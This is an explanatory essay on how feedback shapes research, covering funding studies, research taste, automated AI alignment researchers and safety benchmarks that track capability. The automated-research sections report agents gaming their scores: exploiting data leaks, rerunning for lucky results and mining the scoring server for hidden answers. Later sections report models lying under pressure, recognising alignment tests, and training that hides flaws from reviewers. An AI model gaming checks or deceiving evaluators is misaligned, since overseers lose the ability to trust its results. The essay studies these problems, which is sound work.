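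*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story and then examines whether a more patient funder would lead more scientists to take such risks. It compares the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation that funds biologists. A standard NIH grant usually lasted three years and paid for a particular project. HHMI typically appointed people for five years, renewed most of them at least once, and let them change direction freely.

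The study compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to seek most of their funding elsewhere, especially from the NIH. The two groups worked in the same fields, but the HHMI scientists had stronger records at appointment. Azoulay and colleagues therefore removed people with no reasonable counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed.

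| Papers, ranked by citations | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment on number published |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |

The effect on the most-cited papers is large but uncertain. The standard error that Azoulay and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly +23% to +215%. A simpler method, which also compares changes over time but does not weight the prize winners, gives an estimate of +44%.

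HHMI scientists also had more failures. After their appointment, they published about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. Their topics changed more too. The increase in failures is what one would expect if they were taking more risks, and it would be surprising if HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to become more successful.

For about three years after appointment, the HHMI scientists published at about the same rate as the weighted comparison group, and may briefly have produced fewer highly cited papers. They moved ahead only after four or five years. Someone who evaluated the programme after the length of a typical NIH grant could have concluded that it had no effect.

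The comparison has two main weaknesses. HHMI did not choose people at random, and its selectors may have recognised that some scientists were about to try something new, even if their published work didn't yet show it. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than those who relied on the NIH. That doesn't settle which system is more efficient, because a paper that starts a new field is worth more than an ordinary one, and extra money may not buy many more good ideas. But patience can't account for all of the higher output. The results also may not apply to less exceptional scientists.

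### Frequent information and frequent judgement

The HHMI study is sometimes relevant to arguments against short feedback loops, but its scientists had plenty of feedback. They met other HHMI scientists every year to discuss their work, and panels of distinguished researchers gave them detailed criticism when their appointments came up for renewal. NIH scientists received comments of varying quality on their grant applications and no meaningful feedback between applications.

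HHMI was more lenient in how it acted on that information. At the end of the first term, about 15% of scientists lost their appointments, and the number and quality of their papers had no measurable effect on who was renewed. At the end of the second term, 28% of the remaining scientists lost theirs. This time better results clearly helped, with each additional paper in the top 1% raising the chance of renewal by about five percentage points. Scientists who were not renewed still received two years of reduced funding while they looked for other support.

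HHMI also funded people rather than projects, so its scientists could drop an idea as soon as it looked bad without breaking an agreement to finish it. The study is therefore evidence against punishing researchers for early failure, but it doesn't show that they should keep working on a failing project or avoid finding out that it is failing.

HHMI provided better criticism, more freedom, longer appointments and more money together, so we can't tell from its results how much each one contributed. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) used a laboratory experiment to isolate the effects of pay and the threat of being stopped. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a profitable strategy in the business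 district but mentioned never having tried another location. The best strategy was to sell near the school, with a very different recipe and a lower price.

After every round, all participants learned their profit and received a customer comment about one of their choices, such as whether the lemonade was too sweet. Ederer and Manso varied only how participants earned money and whether poor early results could end the experiment.

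| Terms | Effect of poor profits in the first ten rounds | Found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | None | 60% |
| Share of all profits | Lower pay | 40% |
| Share of profits from the last ten rounds | None | 80% |
| Same, with a threat of early termination | Experiment may end | 45% |
| Same, with compensation for early termination | Experiment may end, with a payment | 65% |

People who earned a share of all profits tended to stay in the business district and make small changes to the old strategy. In the first ten rounds, they chose another location about half the time, compared with 80% for people who earned a share of only the later profits. People on a fixed wage were also free to explore, but they did so less carefully. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for later profits. Tying pay to later profits therefore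 worked better than making pay independent of profits altogether.

The groups on the first three contracts had between 46 and 51 members each, so the differences are only roughly known. Delayed profit-sharing had an advantage of 40 percentage points over ordinary profit-sharing (95% interval about 22 to 58) and 20 points over a fixed wage (about 2 to 38). These intervals come from a simple calculation.

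This experiment shows more clearly than the HHMI study that early penalties can discourage exploration, because it assigned them at random. But sessions lasted about an hour, and the payoffs made it hard to improve much without leaving the familiar location. People on ordinary profit-sharing might have done best if the previous manager's strategy had needed only small improvements. Ederer and Manso also gave everyone feedback at the same rate, so their results can't show whether faster feedback helps.

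Gustavo Manso co-authored both studies and developed the theory of incentives that they support, so an independent check would be valuable. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore have registered one, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with planned dates from March 2025 to April 2026. It uses the same lemonade-stand task and the three main payment schemes. The registry entry lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

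An AI safety organisation could use the distinction between information and judgement when it sets up short projects. Under a time box, researchers can learn quickly that an approach isn't working and move to another without losing their jobs, which is close to the freedom that HHMI offered. But if a young researcher needs an impressive result every few months to get the next position, the same time box could have the same effect as the termination threat, whatever the manager intended, and give the researcher good reason to choose a safe project from the start. It can also be hard to separate advice from judgement when one person gives both, as ARPA-E's programme directors do.

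### How far back to look

Two US studies from the 1960s worked backward from successful technologies to see what sort of research had made them possible. They reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they looked back over different lengths of time.

The Department of Defense ran the first study, Project Hindsight, to learn what it had gained from its own research. Sherwin and Isenson summarised the findings in *Project Hindsight* (1967). The researchers compared recent weapons with systems that had done similar jobs 10 to 20 years earlier, and listed the innovations that made the newer ones better or cheaper. The improvement came from many innovations working together, and no single discovery explained most of it. Only 10% of those innovations already existed when engineers designed the earlier systems.

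Hindsight classified 91% of the innovations as technology and 9% as science. Nearly 95% came from work aimed at a known defence need, and only 0.3% from undirected science. Taken alone, these figures suggest that research should have a clear practical purpose and a user who can say whether it worked.

But Hindsight didn't examine knowledge that the old and new systems shared, so if both relied on physics from the 1920s, that physics got no credit. The researchers said their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They also found that even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to become useful in a larger system, so undirected work had little chance to become useful within the period they studied.

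The second study, TRACES, challenged these conclusions. It examined newer civilian technologies, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and traced their origins much further back. About 70% of the events it identified were "non-mission" research, meaning research not directed at a particular practical goal, and these events tended to happen early.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already complete | Mission-oriented events already complete |
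|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

These figures allow an estimate of what TRACES would have found with a shorter look-back. The estimate assumes that the 30% of events outside the non-mission category all followed the mission-oriented timing. If the researchers had counted only the last 20 years before each innovation, the non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about 53%. With a 10-year limit, it would have been about 48%. Undirected research can therefore look like the main source of progress or like one of two roughly equal sources, depending on how far back a study looks.

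The look-back doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since 48% is still far from Hindsight's 0.3%. The studies also used different categories, and TRACES chose fairly new technologies, which are more likely to depend on recent science than the next version of an existing weapon is. Hindsight's researchers recognised that some innovations mattered more than others, but their percentages count each one equally, so the transistor is a single event even though it transformed electronics.

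Neither study can show which kind of research gives better value for effort. Both began with technologies that succeeded, so they left out research that led nowhere. Undirected research that produced 70% of the important events would look like a poor investment if it used 90% of the money, but an excellent one if it used 20%.

Which study is more relevant to an AI safety researcher depends partly on how much time remains before AGI. According to TRACES, 85% of the useful non-mission events occurred more than ten years before the innovation. If those delays applied to AI safety, someone who expects AGI within five years would have little reason to start undirected work now, while someone who expects it in 30 years would have much more. The delays may be shorter in a field where people can publish an idea and try it on a computer the same week. A short deadline limits how long researchers can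 wait for undirected work to produce results, but it doesn't make directed research effective.

### When to trust research taste

Researchers who choose a project without good evidence often rely on "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas are promising. In McNerney and colleagues' model, taste would be whatever lets an inventor do better than random attempts. If experienced researchers have it, they need less feedback on each project, but they could have gained it only from earlier feedback.

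*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when people should trust intuitive judgement. Kahneman's background was in research on biases in judgement, and Klein's was in research on how skilled people make decisions in practice. They agreed that the likely quality of an intuition depends on whether the environment is predictable enough and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them requires long practice with quick, clear feedback.

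A predictable environment can still contain a lot of luck. In poker, good decisions often lose, but they reliably improve the odds, so players can learn to make them. Research taste could therefore be real even if most of a skilled researcher's projects fail.

The length of a project affects how quickly anyone can acquire or recognise this skill. Someone who completes a project every two weeks sees about 130 results in five years, compared with 10 for someone whose projects take six months. Suppose a researcher with good taste chooses successful projects 40% of the time and one with ordinary taste 20% of the time. Over ten projects, the better researcher's expected number of successes is four, and the ordinary one still has about a 12% chance of achieving at least that many. Over 130 projects, the expected numbers are 52 and 26, and an observer could almost certainly tell the two researchers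 apart.

This is a strong argument for short projects as training, even if long ones sometimes produce more important results. But people learn to predict the kinds of results they observe. An experimenter who runs many quick tests on current models can develop a good sense of which tests will give clear answers, and a theorist can learn which conjectures are likely to be true by proving some and finding counterexamples to others. Neither has seen whether a method controls an AI far more capable than people, so neither has had the feedback that Kahneman and Klein would require before trusting an intuition about whether a method will work on such an AI.

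Capecchi's surprising success isn't enough to show that his reviewers had poor taste, because they may have judged his chances correctly. If they gave similar proposals a 2% chance and 2% of those proposals worked, their estimates would be excellent. Their advice could still be bad if they undervalued success. To assess their judgment, someone would have to compare many of their predictions with the results, including for projects they advised against.

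Laboratories could collect this kind of evidence about their own researchers. Before a project begins, several people could write down how likely it is to produce a stated result, and the laboratory could later compare their estimates with what happened. Over a few years, it would learn whose judgement to trust about short experiments on existing models, the kind for which DeepMind's team credits Lindsey's group with unusually good taste. It would learn much less about whose judgement to trust on which experiments will matter for AGI.

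## Automated researchers on problems with a score

In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, a team of five AI agents usually tried, within two days, more than 150 ways to fix a flaw in a model. They worked this fast partly because a computer scored each attempt. Experiments like these show how very fast feedback can help research on problems that have a score, and how much that research then depends on the score.

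### Three ways to judge research

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate the results. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number go up" research, in which one clear quantity, such as how accurately a model predicts text, shows whether an attempt worked. Normal science, such as most physics or biology, takes more judgement about whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but scientists can usually test competing interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, neither experiment nor formal proof can settle a question, so people can only think about it and argue. Philosophy is one of his main examples, and within AI safety he includes overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe.

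Developers find it much easier to get good work from an AI when they can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it, since people have a strong record of evaluating such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist.

He argues that automating the empirical work would help with the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to help people judge work they struggle to judge unaided, for example by splitting a problem into parts that are easier to check. They could also study models' internal activity, and how their behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, to learn when to trust a model whose answers nobody can check. Developers could then apply what they learned to conceptual research.

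These methods would be difficult to test on conceptual questions, which have few agreed answers to check the results against. Carlsmith acknowledges this and expects researchers to rely partly on results from other subjects. They would then have to assume that a method that picks out good answers in mathematics, for example, also does so in philosophy.

One critic called the three categories a distraction, arguing that all that matters is how easy progress is to verify. Geologists could keep collecting evidence for plate tectonics until the doubters gave in, but a bad philosophical idea can survive indefinitely because nobody can produce evidence that decisive. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but thought it important to know what makes verification easy. The critic's simpler scale has the advantage of not implying that work with a score is always easy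 to verify. It can be much harder to tell whether a score measures the right thing than to see whether it rose.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements and seeing how much of the strong model's ability this brings out. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026) gave this problem to AI agents. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one about half a billion.

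They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is

PGR = (*result* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*).

Here *weak* is the weak model's score, *ceiling* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *result* is the strong model's score after training with only the weak model's help. If the weak model scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a result of 64.6 gives a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and a result of 79.4 gives 19.4/20 = 0.97. The PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model, and negative if it does worse. The measure is more precise when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is wide, since a one-point error in the result changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 when it is 4.

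Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, while a server returned the PGR of each submission. After five more days, and 800 agent-hours in total, the agents reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 110 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' versions to start from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, but it does show that a company can buy a lot of useful research labour for $18,000 when a problem has a clear score.

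The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions they soon converged on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Wen and colleagues found in early trials that a fixed workflow made the agents less effective. Agents that could organise their own work tested ideas in small experiments before committing to full training, much as Steinhardt advises human researchers.

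### How far the April results carried over

To check whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of the best from the chat task to judging maths answers and computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

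Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the record. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". The trial covered only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better trial might succeed. The April experiment does not show that the agents' methods improve a commercial model.

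The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data that revealed correct answers without help from the weak model. Others repeated training runs and kept the one that scored highest by luck, or used the scoring server to work out answers that the researchers had hidden. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

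Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were in effect choosing their methods partly by their results on the test set, so 0.97 is probably too high. The results on maths and coding are better evidence of what the methods can do. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar examples of the same task didn't always help either, because those examples contained some of the same misleading patterns as the maths and coding data.

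### Ten known alignment failures

Anthropic's August experiment had stricter checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve the models' scores on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the agents had closed.

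The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, it scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If it makes no progress on even one benchmark, it scores zero, so an agent couldn't do well by exploiting a single benchmark.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
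|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape its answers | 60% |
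| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Gaining needless advantages by covert or harmful means | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. Another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also discarded methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

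The researchers withheld one further benchmark for each failure from the agents. On all ten of these, the agents' top-scoring method did better than the original model. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When tested with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise in this way, which is evidence for testing a safety method on several different measures at once.

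Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they report came from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out and scored. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and a team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Model fees were about $4 per agent-hour, or roughly $130 for the five agents over that time, excluding the cost of training, while the human researchers earned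 $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap because, under the scoring rule, an idea that improves three benchmarks but misses a fourth scores zero. The agents could see which benchmark they had missed and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero.

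The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore present the comparison as support for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

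In another test, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because all the agents first read a survey of human research and people had made the benchmarks. The study might best be read as evidence about the value of feedback, since it compares people who had one attempt with agents who could learn from many.

A later version of the paper makes narrower claims. Its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably", and its abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

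The study also includes an early trial closer to commercial use. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April trial with Sonnet 4. But the agent was now trying to improve the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

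### Research questions without a score

The model that did so well in August did much worse on questions that had no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data has been given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper, which a member of the original research team then graded.

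The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised nine of the study's 11 co-authors, who had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents abandoned them after small tests, often on invented or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that a detector of the intended kind could not work. Its grader called this conclusion "a huge leap". In terms of the earlier model of time boxes, these trials were too weak to give good directions much chance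 of showing promise.

The agents consulted AI reviewers, who pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer recommended rejection every time. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to fake a good result, and the agents readily dropped attractive claims that failed their tests.

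When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared, though this agent used up its budget in just over two days. The evidence still comes from only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI research will soon escape human control, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

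The August agents also had an easier standard to meet, because they had to beat an idea that somebody developed in a day rather than write a paper for a top conference. They could also make about 150 attempts at each problem, while the graders in this study saw one paper per question. An expert who needed two days to review each paper would take 300 working days to review 150.

In Carlsmith's terms, these questions were normal science. The graders easily recognised bad answers, which fits his view that people can evaluate such work. The bad answers also show that being able to evaluate research is not enough to automate it, since developers still need agents that can do the research well.

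### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude from the April experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that enough cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste.

A simple calculation supports this when ideas are easy to generate. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work, and a test passes all of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 ideas, 20 good ones and 49 bad ones will pass, so only 29% of the apparent successes are real. Testing 2,000 ideas doubles the number of apparent successes, but still only 29% are real. A better test that passes only 0.5% of bad ideas raises the share to 80%. A person with ten ideas a year could check each one by hand, but nobody can do that for the thousands an agent produces.

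The two Anthropic studies are consistent with this. In the April study, the researchers did not let the agents optimise for the maths and coding tasks because the agents kept finding ways around them. In the August study, whether methods generalised depended on the number and variety of benchmarks.

The claim is less convincing for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received sound criticism and failed to act on it, so a better evaluation might not have improved their papers. Better evaluation could still help if developers used a reliable AI reviewer to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the study whether its AI reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything.

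Designing an evaluation may also be among the hardest work to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast "crisp" tasks, where people can verify success, with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think one of these is deciding what a test result implies about a future model's alignment. If people make consistent mistakes about which tests are relevant, agents trained on their judgements will learn the same mistakes, and reviewers will probably miss them.

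Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about combining the results of several tests. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only 0.1% of the time, but if the tests all miss the danger for the same reason, it will pass all three 10% of the time. Agents with the same training are more likely to share such blind spots, and they can produce far more evidence than people could check for hidden connections. As automation advances, people may make fewer judgements, but a mistake in any of them will affect more research.

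Some evaluation design work seems easier to hand over to agents. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. Agents could then start working on the failure sooner, but someone would still have to notice it first.

### Which research AI will speed up first

If agents do best where feedback is clear, they may speed up work on making AI more capable before they do much for safety. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. It rates five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including feedback quality, the need for original insight and how much a shortage of computing power limits progress. Higher ratings mean the work should be easier to speed up, and the weighted average is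 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

Almost all of this difference comes from feedback, on which capabilities research averages 7.5 and safety research 3.4. Without feedback, and with the other weights unchanged, the averages are 6.0 and 5.9, because safety research is less limited by computing power, which roughly cancels out its other disadvantages. The forecast's reliability therefore depends on whether its feedback scores, and the heavy weight it gives them, are right. Its author spent about a week on it, averaged in some ratings from AI models, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

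A commenter under the forecast expects delays to hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. To find out whether an AI can do a week's work, developers have to let it work for a week or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Much alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues fear that delays will hold back alignment research more. Their agents could try so many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train and the benchmarks were quick to run. Some of the worst failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each attempt took two days to test, a team of five agents would get five results in the time it now takes to get about 150.

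Both arguments could be right, because the delay depends on which ability or failure researchers need to observe. The experiments so far can't show which field will speed up first. Anthropic chose problems that were easy to measure, so its results show that agents can make progress on measurable safety problems, but not how much of safety research is measurable. That uncertainty matters for companies such as OpenAI, which plans to automate research in general by 2028.

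The forecast recommends that safety researchers turn more of their problems into ones with a score, for example by building model organisms. The April experiment suggests that they would need to design the scoring carefully. Goodhart's law applies to human researchers too, but within days, nine agents working around the clock found flaws in a scoring system that its designers had missed.

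## How feedback from current systems can mislead

Anthropic's researchers found the flaws in their scoring system by checking how the agents had earned their scores. Misleading feedback is harder to notice when no cheating is involved. A safety score can rise only because models have become more capable. Training can remove the signs of a problem without fixing the problem. A method can also pass every available test, then fail in a dangerous situation that none of the tests resembled.

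### Safety scores that follow capability

New models often do better than old ones on tests of safety as well as on tests of ability. To find out how closely the two are connected, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s result on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

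*score*ᵢ = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability scores, which compares how the two scores rank the models. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

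| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
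| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

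Whether a score tracks capability sometimes depends on the formula used. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when it claims to be 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain gets a better score, 0.10, even though it is overconfident and the first model is well calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

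A benchmark can correlate highly with capabilities and still measure something important. More capable models may really believe fewer misconceptions, but developers would have got that improvement anyway, so it isn't evidence that safety research worked. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave such problems to future models and work on ones that will persist. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

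Research advice that assumes present trends will continue can mislead, as results on the TruthfulQA benchmark show. Larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated misconceptions more often, but even larger models later reversed the trend. A researcher extrapolating from the early results would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling as models grew.

The study also calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, which goes well beyond its data. MT-Bench measures whether people would like a chatbot's answers, whereas much of the theory concerns systems that please people until they benefit from stopping. The study acknowledges that current alignment benchmarks would not capture dangerous exceptions of this kind.

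### When weakness looks like safety

TruthfulQA rewards correct answers, so a model can do well on it by knowing more facts, whether or not it is honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately. They asked each model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to state the opposite, for instance in a press statement. They counted a lie when the statement contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 87.3% and −59.9%).

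The second figure may exaggerate how much less honest the larger models were. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lied. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that evades every question gets a perfect score. Cases in which the model has no consistent belief to contradict don't count either, so a model with little knowledge has fewer chances to lie.

AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, has a similar weakness. It scores a model by how much of a harmful task it completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with two other agent benchmarks on 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored as the safest on AgentHarm but was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions.

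Those records come from R-Judge, which asks a model to say which of them are unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). Suppose a share *π* of the records is unsafe and a program flags all of them without reading any. Its recall is 1 and its precision is *π*, so

F1 = 2*π*/(1 + *π*).

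Because 52.7% of the records are harmful, a program that labels every record harmful gets an F1 score of 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models with valid results. F1 also correlated strongly with the models' general knowledge (0.76), but the share of harmless records that the models correctly labeled harmless, calculated from the same answers, had almost no correlation with it (0.16).

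Comparing only a few models can also mislead. In an early set of seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off between performance on AgentHarm and clearing harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

Even a good test of what a model knows may be a weak predictor of what it will do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in several benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

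### Training away what reviewers can see

Better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem, because developers also train their models in response to what they observe. John Wentworth meant his story of the software executive, whose bonus scheme taught programmers to suppress error messages, as an analogy for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people judge a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth accepts that RLHF fixes some problems. But people consistently overlook certain mistakes, and training will favour those mistakes. This can happen with quite weak models and without any intention to deceive.

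Suppose a model has 100 flaws and reviewers can see 80 of them. Training removes 60 of the visible flaws and changes the other 20 so that reviewers no longer notice them. Reviewers now see no flaws, but 40 remain. If they assume that they still catch four flaws in five, they will conclude that the model is almost perfect, whereas before the training they knew that something was wrong.

Wentworth thinks an AI company is quite likely to see some warning signs, train until they disappear and never deal with the cause. One objection is that large organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with 20th-century capabilities.

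There is less direct evidence of how much RLHF hides. RLHF may contribute to the sycophancy result, since a model trained for approval might learn to agree with people, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation with capability was almost the same in base models (−65.6%), before any fine-tuning for chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a better example, because the Anthropic alignment tests it recognised resembled scenarios from its training.

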